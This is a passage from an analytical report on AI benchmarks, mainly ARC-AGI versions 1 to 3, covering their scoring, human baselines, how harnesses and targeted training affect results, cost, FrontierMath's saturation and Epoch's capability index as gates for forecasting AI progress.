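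ARC-AGI-2 tasks also take people longer than ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives average solving times of about 30 seconds for the first version and 300 seconds for the second. The ARC-AGI-2 paper gives 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds) for the second, so the increase may be closer to fivefold than tenfold.

### An interactive environment from the third version

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games called *environments*. Of the 135 environments, 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. At each turn, the player presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes a move, depending on what the game allows. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The player gets no explanation of the rules or the aim.

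One of the public environments is called ls20, because ARC Prize thinks a descriptive name might be a hint. The player has to press keys to find out what they do, and has only three lives, which careless experiments can use up. The game has seven levels. The first is an easy introduction that random key presses would complete about once in 355 attempts, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

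ARC Prize divides the player's work into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. For example, a game might have keys that move a block, which changes colour when it crosses a striped cell. The player has to try the keys (exploration), work out what striped cells do (modelling), guess that the block must match the colour of a gate (goal-setting) and find a route across the right cells (planning). In most benchmarks, the instructions would state the goal.

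The designers also avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green meaning "go". The private games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the earlier versions.

### Scoring the number of actions

The first two versions count only correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 also counts how many actions the player takes, because someone who quickly understands a game wastes few moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the score for a completed level is

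(human actions ÷ AI actions)².

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

At launch, the score for a level was capped at 1, so an AI gained nothing by beating the human baseline. In April 2026 ARC Prize raised the cap to 1.15, which lets a very efficient level partly make up for an inefficient one. (The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text and the scoring guide both give 1.15.)

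Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third, and never completes the fourth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 25%.

An AI that completes three of the five levels cannot score more than 6/15, or 40%, however efficiently it plays. The total score is the average over all games.

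In its official tests, ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An AI that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 would fail the level instead of scoring 1%. The lowest possible score for completing a level is about (1/5)² = 4%.

Squaring also makes the total score rise faster than efficiency does. An AI that completes the same levels in half as many actions can score four times as high.

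### How people scored

ARC Prize says that people can solve every task in all three versions. That doesn't mean a typical person would get 100%, as the test results show:

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 2 on the private tasks | 407 | 486 |
| Minimum for including a task | One of three people solved it | Two people solved at least part of it within two tries | Two people completed every level |
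| Results | 97% and 98% | 66% of attempted test grids solved | 42% of attempts at public games completed |

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. It tested far more tasks than it needed and kept those that enough people solved. Performance was not clearly related to occupation or to experience in mathematics or programming, which supports the claim that the tasks don't depend on specialist knowledge. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* asks why only two to five of nine people found the intended solution on some tasks.

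For the third version, ARC Prize paid people similarly and had about ten people try each game once. It asked them to stop after 20 minutes and made them stop after 30. The 42% in the table is the combined result for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, where people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts. (That page gives the total number of participants as 458, not 486.) All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, and two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest did.

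Six of the 13 people who tried ls20 completed it. Two others finished five of its seven levels, and the remaining five finished two at most. Even with perfect efficiency, the 13 would have averaged at most about 56%. An AI that scores 60% on ARC-AGI-3 might therefore be doing better than most people, even though the official human score is 100%.

ARC Prize sets the baseline number of actions for a level using only people who completed it. It takes their median action count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. It originally used the second-best player's count but found that luck affected the result too much.

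A forum commenter, momom2, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure to get the result they wanted. The criticism is fair for the human score, which ARC Prize guaranteed by removing any game that too few people completed, but less convincing for the AI scores. A model that completed every level at the slowest permitted speed would have scored about 4%, so the models that scored under 1% must have failed nearly all the levels.

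### The long plateau and o3

For years, making language models bigger barely raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and its GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a post by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. Developers scaled up their largest models more than 10,000-fold in that time. Programs built specially for the puzzles did better, but their best score rose only from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024.

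Two methods then raised scores within a few months. In the 2024 competition, the leading teams adapted their models to each puzzle during the test, for example by adjusting the parameters. The winners scored 53.5%. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained partly on the public puzzles. It scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, ARC Prize called this "a genuine breakthrough" and said that brute force alone could not explain it.

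Chollet and colleagues later estimated the cost at $200 per task for the lower score and $20,000 per task for the higher one. At $200 each, 100 tasks would cost $20,000, twice the limit under which ARC Prize had accepted the lower score for its public leaderboard. The version of o3 that OpenAI eventually released scored only 53% at its medium setting.

After o3, ARC Prize began to report cost alongside accuracy. This was useful because systems with similar scores could differ in cost-efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests.

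### The rise on the second version

Scores fell back to nearly zero on ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the test, language models without reasoning scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in single digits. ARC Prize regards any score below 5% as mostly noise.

| System | Date of result | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 competition | May 2025 | 17% | 1.6% |
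| Winner of the 2024 competition | May 2025 | 56% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium setting | May 2025 | 53% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.2, highest setting | Late 2025 | Not stated | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% |

GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per task. In the 2025 competition, where entrants could use only four modest chips, a team from Nvidia won with a score of 24%. Nobody claimed the grand prize for reaching 85%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that commercial models had passed that mark less than a year later. ARC-AGI-2 had lasted about 16 months, compared with five years for ARC-AGI-1.

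### From under 1% to 62.7% on the third version

In summer 2025, ARC Prize ran a competition with a few preview games. The winning program scored 12.58% on the hidden games. It used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of those actions as possible so that it might win by chance. For the final version, ARC Prize generally required that random play complete a level in no more than one in 10,000 attempts, though it allowed easier first levels.

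The leading general-purpose models scored very low when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a best score of 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After the rule changes in April, the best launch score was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. If each game had five levels, a model could get this score by completing only the first level of about four of the 55 semi-private games, as efficiently as a person.

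| Model | Date | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By mid-2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

After GPT-5.6 Sol's result, the blogger Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the trend would put ARC-AGI-3 scores near the maximum by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 then raised the record almost fourfold. It completed five games that no model had completed before, so greater efficiency was only part of the explanation, although a model could raise its score that much by halving its actions on levels it already completed. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so targeted training may also have helped.

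ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full cost of the September result as $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. With less reasoning, Astra scored 38.6% and cost $48,090. The extra reasoning saved money overall because it helped Astra finish in fewer moves, although longer reasoning normally costs more.

Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with a different harness that preserves its reasoning between turns. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave both figures in late October. An AI that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline would also score 62.7%.

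### What ARC Prize says the tests signalled

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) claims that the foundation's earlier tests "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents". It also argues that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to show precisely when leading models began to reason about unfamiliar problems.

The results from reasoning models support ARC Prize's case. The plateau in ARC-AGI-1 scores was evidence that larger language models still lacked some ability, and scores jumped when reasoning models arrived. Scores also jumped on other benchmarks, such as the science questions in GPQA Diamond. But GPT-4o could already answer nearly half of those questions, while it scored only 5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the jump on ARC-AGI-1 was clearer evidence of a new ability.

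It is too strong to say that ARC-AGI scores predicted advances in AI. OpenAI had already built o3 when the score jumped, and nobody could have worked out from the plateau when it would end. The evidence that the scores predicted better coding agents is even weaker. Coding agents improved in the same year as ARC-AGI-2 scores, but reasoning training probably contributed to both.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI* defines AGI as matching the learning efficiency of humans. ARC Prize doesn't think reasoning models have reached it. It argues that these models still depend on knowledge of a subject and on exact feedback about which answers are right, as in mathematics and coding. Each new version of the test is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that ARC Prize presented the third version as a warning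 system for AGI. Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The best score then rose more than a hundredfold in less than six months.

### A gate that is replaced when AI passes it

If AGI means learning any skill as efficiently as a person, an AGI should be able to learn these games, so a high score is close to necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Each version is most useful for detecting the lack of one ability. ARC-AGI-1 tested whether a system could adapt to a new puzzle at all, ARC-AGI-2 tested whether it could combine several new rules, and ARC-AGI-3 tested whether it could work out what to do without instructions.

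ARC Prize's later tests were mostly not a reaction to AI doing well on earlier ones. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, three years before o3. Chollet had already called his test a work in progress in 2019, and ARC-AGI-3 is close to the interactive version he suggested then, which would be scored by how much feedback a system needed to learn each task.

However, Chollet also went much further in 2019 and suggested that a system that matched humans on the puzzles could use a handful of demonstrations to learn a wide range of tasks that normally require human-level intelligence. He called this claim "highly speculative" and warned that shortcuts might undermine it. AI systems now score 97.5% on those puzzles, yet ARC Prize says they still have limited ability to handle unfamiliar subjects. So by the foundation's account, systems have passed ARC-AGI-1 without reaching the stage Chollet had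 in mind.

The meaning of a score also depends on what kind of system achieved it. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model designed for the puzzles. Training and testing it took about four hours on one H100 chip. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks, which is close to o3's first score, although those tasks are easier than the hidden ones. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Few people would call this model a step towards AGI, so a forecaster who set a gate at 75% on ARC-AGI-1 would need to specify that only general-purpose models count.

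Even a failed test may reveal little about whether AI has reached a stage defined by economic or scientific impact. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, yet OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the model has solved longstanding problems in mathematics and attributes the low score to the test setup. An AI could transform research while remaining bad at unfamiliar games, so using the games as a gate to transformative AI could produce a false fail.

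ARC Prize's real gate to AGI is the point at which it can no longer find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. According to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3, a game-based agentic benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize was already working on a fourth version in March 2026 and planned a fifth. This gate fits the foundation's definition of AGI better than any single score, but it is almost useless for forecasting. A forecaster can estimate when a model will reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3, but whether designers run out of ideas depends on how hard they look and which abilities they think to test. The gate's main advantage is that companies can't train a model on a test that nobody has written yet.

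## What a high ARC-AGI score does and does not show

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same hidden games in ARC-AGI-3. The main difference was the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers during a test. If a forecaster had set a gate at 85%, Astra would have passed it with only one of the two harnesses.

### What the harness changes

A language model retains nothing between requests, so each time it has to choose a move, the harness sends it a text describing what has happened so far. In ARC Prize's official setup for GPT-5.6 Sol, this text contained earlier grids, earlier moves and the model's short replies, but not its private reasoning. The instructions in *ARC-AGI-3* said that the model's entire reply would be carried to the next turn. A model that had worked out a rule therefore had to write it in its reply or work it out again.

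OpenAI explains that the harness also discarded the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. A 64 × 64 grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there was room for only about 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for one level of the public game vc33, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end.

OpenAI ran Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps Sol's private reasoning in the conversation, and *compaction* summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

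The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Sol's official score of 7.8%. This exaggerates the effect of the settings, because the 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, which are harder. On the same games, the settings multiplied the score by 2.9, not by almost 5. The article also compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private games. Those scores also come from different sets of games, so they don't show which model was better.

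ARC Prize itself tested Astra in both kinds of setup. Its Standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while its Provider Adapter harness uses retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
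| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

More reasoning raised scores a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning switched off. The adapter presumably had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so another of its features, such as compaction, probably accounted for most of the gain.

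Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had also made this comparison, points out that the two scores come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

ARC Prize also says that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports that this result comes from the adapter run. The run without the adapter could hardly have produced it, because a level completed in fewer actions than the human baseline earns full marks, and doing that on 96% of levels would give a score far above 62.7%.

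### Which harness is fair

OpenAI argues that it trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. A test that deletes this reasoning therefore measures the model in conditions it wasn't made for. The human results support this argument, since the people ARC Prize tested could remember what they were thinking a move earlier.

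ARC Prize argues for a plain harness because it treats every model the same and exposes weaknesses that a company's engineers might otherwise cover up. Engineers can build their own understanding of the games into a harness, and the score then partly measures the engineers' understanding. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also argues that a future AGI won't need help designed for a particular task.

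ARC Prize supports this with a test of a harness from Duke University, which lets a model run Python code to search its record of past moves. The researchers designed the harness using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and a model using it completed all three in about as many actions as people did. ARC Prize then tried harnesses like this on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

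The two examples don't quite support ARC Prize's conclusion that success with a specially engineered harness doesn't carry over from games the designers have seen to games they haven't. TR87 isn't one of the three games the researchers designed for, so the harness seems to have worked on one new game and failed on another. The safer conclusion is that a hand-built harness may not work on the next game. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids well enough to play, although it scored zero without the harness.

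Chollet responded to OpenAI's results by ruling out any harness that was "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. These rules allow retained reasoning and compaction but exclude the Duke harness. Chollet acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but considered this acceptable if they clearly reported the settings and the cost. The Decoder reads his reply as an admission that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

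Chollet's rule is sensible, but what counts as general-purpose will change. Asking a model to reason step by step began, according to ARC Prize, as an external technique used with GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into o1. ARC Prize expects other good harness ideas to be built into models too. So a method it excludes this year could be a standard feature of next year's models.

Harnesses also raise scores for models from other companies. TNW reports that Nvidia built one that took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, has a self-reported score of 99.95% for the same model, with a minimal harness that developers also use in ordinary products. That score would mean much less if it came from the public games. If general-purpose harnesses do this well on hidden games, Opus 5 already had most of the ability that people credited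 to Astra about six weeks later.

ARC Prize now plans to publish both a Standard score and an adapter score for each model. The Standard score is better for comparing models, and the adapter score is better for estimating what a customer could build with one. A forecaster who uses ARC-AGI-3 as a gate should choose one of the two scores before the results come in.

### Practice on similar puzzles

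A company can raise a model's score without any harness by training it on large numbers of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an easy way to do this. A model invents new ARC-style puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles will be very different from those the model has practised, even if it has never seen the test puzzles themselves.

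ARC Prize believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or on purpose. Its main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test gives models grids of numbers and doesn't mention ARC-AGI or which colour each number stands for, but Gemini correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. This is strong evidence that Google trained Gemini on ARC material, but the model could have picked up the colours from ordinary web pages, since thousands of people have written about the public puzzles. It doesn't show that Google trained Gemini on millions of imitation puzzles, or how many points any such training added.

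For ARC-AGI-3, the best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, scored about 20 times as high on ARC-AGI-3 as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that it improved far less on Witness. In a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data from the genre.

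Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the conventional puzzle may not test novelty at all, and that one bad result on an odd game could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite its much lower total score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but they were much smaller.

The sizes of the two improvements are hard to compare because ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency, which magnifies any improvement in play. Rankings are more useful because they depend less on the scoring formula. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, well ahead of the roughly 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models. On Witness, it scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. We would expect a lead to disappear on a similar private test if part of it came from targeted training. But Witness scores don't reveal what data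 Anthropic used, and a single small benchmark isn't enough to determine how much of the lead was real.

Ning compares this to the history of coding tests, in which models first mastered HumanEval, an easy benchmark, then harder competitions, and now do much practical programming. If he is right, training aimed at ARC-AGI-3 may eventually produce broad skill at unfamiliar games. But the score would rise before the general ability did, and a gate based on the score would open too early.

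### What the score cost

OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per task. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%, which cut the share of failed tasks by about half. Both scores came from the same system, so reporting them without the costs can make a much larger budget look like a better system.

A year later, systems were solving the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at far lower cost. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost of that year's winning competition entry at $0.20 per task. Longterm Wiki reproduces ARC Prize's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 and for a system the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro to refine the model's answers.

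| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition winner | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Poetiq's system | 54% | $30 |

Poetiq's system scores about one percentage point higher than GPT-5.2 but costs nearly 16 times as much to run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots every score against its cost, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. According to the leaderboard, scores typically level off as models reason for longer, so an analyst who sees several points on a model's curve can tell whether spending more would still raise its score.

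Cost matters even more for ARC-AGI-3, because its score measures efficiency only in actions. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and they tried about nine games per session, so each game cost between $13 and $21. Astra needed fewer moves than the testers but cost more than 16 times as much per game. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires human-level efficiency. Even on these games, whether Astra meets that requirement depends on whether efficiency is measured in moves or money.

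Prices are a rough guide to efficiency, since companies set them and can change them at any time. They also leave out what the company spent on preparing the model. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on ARC puzzles in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, and it solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. The 67 cents includes the cost of training, which Astra's $342 for playing leaves out.

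### What produced the right answers

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 check only the finished grid. A solver that noticed an accidental pattern gets the same credit as one that understood the intended rule, provided both produce the right cells. A failure doesn't always reflect poor reasoning either, since a model may have found the rule and then made a mistake while writing out 900 cells.

Vakde's model, like Cognizant's, scored respectably without anything close to general intelligence. He chose the benchmark partly because every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so his model could learn the concepts in training and then only had to recombine them. The model scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

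ARC-AGI-3 gives researchers more to examine because they can read a model's reasoning beside each move. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 attempts by the two models, which both scored below 0.5%, to see where they went wrong.

They later did the same for Sol. Alberto quotes their finding that Sol almost always worked out a game's main mechanics and then failed to turn them into a plan. In the game LP85, for example, it worked out that some pieces have to be set aside until they are needed. ARC Prize blamed the failures on Sol's reasoning, which broke down when a plan needed many steps.

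But the harness in that test deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, which would make Sol look unable to plan even if it could. Lost reasoning and weak planning probably both contributed to the low score. Retained reasoning and compaction nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games to 38.3%, still below OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester.

The recent successes look more like understanding. Opus 5 translated some tasks into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before. Astra invented a shorthand for taking notes on each game, which would be of no use to a system trying moves at random. In the game s5i5, it recorded the level, the direction a hub was facing, the lengths of several mechanisms and what each control did.

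In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomed this as vindication of his long-standing argument that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He also called the robustness of the ability "THE key question". ARC-AGI-3 can only partly test this, because its games are small and fully visible and follow fixed rules, which makes them unusually easy to describe in symbols.

### Abilities that the score misses

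Despite its 7.8% score, OpenAI credits Sol with solving longstanding mathematical problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. (The conjecture says that if a network stays connected whenever any one link is cut, some collection of loops runs along every link exactly twice.) OpenAI also said that Sol had post-trained a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by itself.

Sol could play some unfamiliar games. It beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. This is compatible with its ARC-AGI-3 result, because Slay the Spire 2 has written rules and a famous predecessor, while ARC-AGI-3's games have neither. Like Slay the Spire 2, most work that people want from AI comes with instructions and a lot of relevant background knowledge.

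Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 was also much larger than its improvement elsewhere. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for Sol. Astra finished tasks in about half the time. TNW reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own set of benchmarks, Astra's overall score was no better than its predecessor's. Astra did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge fell from 92% to 51%, which is still very poor.

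The overall ranking depends on which tests go into it. At launch, Artificial Analysis placed Astra five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a later version of the index, in which Astra is eight points ahead of Fable 5.1 and two behind Google's new model. Factual recall remains a weakness across the industry, with the best model scoring 54 on a scale from −100 to +100.

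ARC-AGI was never meant to test knowledge of banking or the ability to recall facts, and poor recall doesn't show that a system learns slowly. But this narrow purpose limits what a high score can be used for. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will replace office workers needs evidence about reliability and about long, messy tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 provides very little of either.

OpenAI used the 99.9% score to announce that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, which had measured it, said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking. But Kamradt said, in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, that Astra had effectively matched people on this benchmark. These statements are consistent because ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill a person can learn, while the benchmark covers one kind of game.

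The score is even less relevant to OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. EconoTimes noted in late October that OpenAI had not reported a result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. Marcus expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers and to struggle with open-ended work. He suggested trying it on the ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had yet managed any of them.

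## Combined capability scores and numbered levels of AI

A gate based on one benchmark stops being useful once the benchmark is *saturated*, meaning the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good systems from better ones. Some researchers avoid this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. Others define numbered levels of AI that don't depend on a particular test.

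### How quickly FrontierMath wore out

In November 2024, Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians released FrontierMath, a set of original and mostly unpublished problems, because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models. The best models solved less than 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems, each based on weeks of research by a professional mathematician. Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some of these for decades.

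It took fourteen months. The first and last three scores below come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). The others come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Problem set | Score on Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
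| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated when Astra solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

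The original problem set also contained many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. It began auditing the problems after OpenAI found more errors than expected, and used two AI models to flag suspicious ones for mathematicians to check.

If the official answers to all 19 of those problems were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original Tier 4. Some of the errors were probably less serious. Still, a forecaster who had set a gate at 70% might have waited for a score no system could reach, which would be a false fail caused entirely by the test. The rise from 38% to 83% reflects both better models and a better answer key.

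In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025), Epoch AI found that all the available models together had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and guessed that more attempts would never take them past 70%. Faulty problems may account for part of that apparent ceiling.

Another worry is that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see some of the problems. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the other 20. Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant, and it isn't evidence that access raised the score.

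A saturated test can no longer measure improvement, but AI may not have mastered the subject. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to write proofs that a computer could check. Astra solved two problems, and the others solved none.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

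The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, so new ones can take over as old ones saturate. It builds on the Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues and uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who took different exams.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

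score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates ability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, without using release dates or training compute. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ability of 150, the expected scores are

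WeirdML: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) ≈ 59%

ARC-AGI: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) ≈ 72%.

If one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, and another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%, the formula gives both a score of 150, even though they have no test in common. In practice, Epoch requires at least four scores for each model, since a single score could be luck.

The formula also shows why scores distinguish models less well as a benchmark saturates. On ARC-AGI, models with abilities of 160 and 166 should score about 96% and 99%. Near the middle of the curve, the same six-point gap in ability would separate their scores by about 30 percentage points. A benchmark with a shallower slope takes longer to saturate. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

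New benchmarks have the opposite problem. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores give little information about how hard the benchmark is, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

### The acceleration in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the highest ECI score from December 2021 to December 2025. Two straight lines that meet in April 2024 fit the data better than one. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 afterwards. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration in October 2024.

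The speed-up is fairly well supported. Epoch repeated the analysis on 2,000 resampled versions of the data, and the two-line model scored better in 80% to 90% of them, depending on the criterion. The size of the speed-up is less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

The date is even less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. That interval ends just before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, but Epoch says the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. This is plausible because the two fitted lines have to meet, so a sudden jump in late 2024 could push the estimated break earlier. However, Epoch didn't test a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper, and if progress sped up gradually, no single date marks the change.

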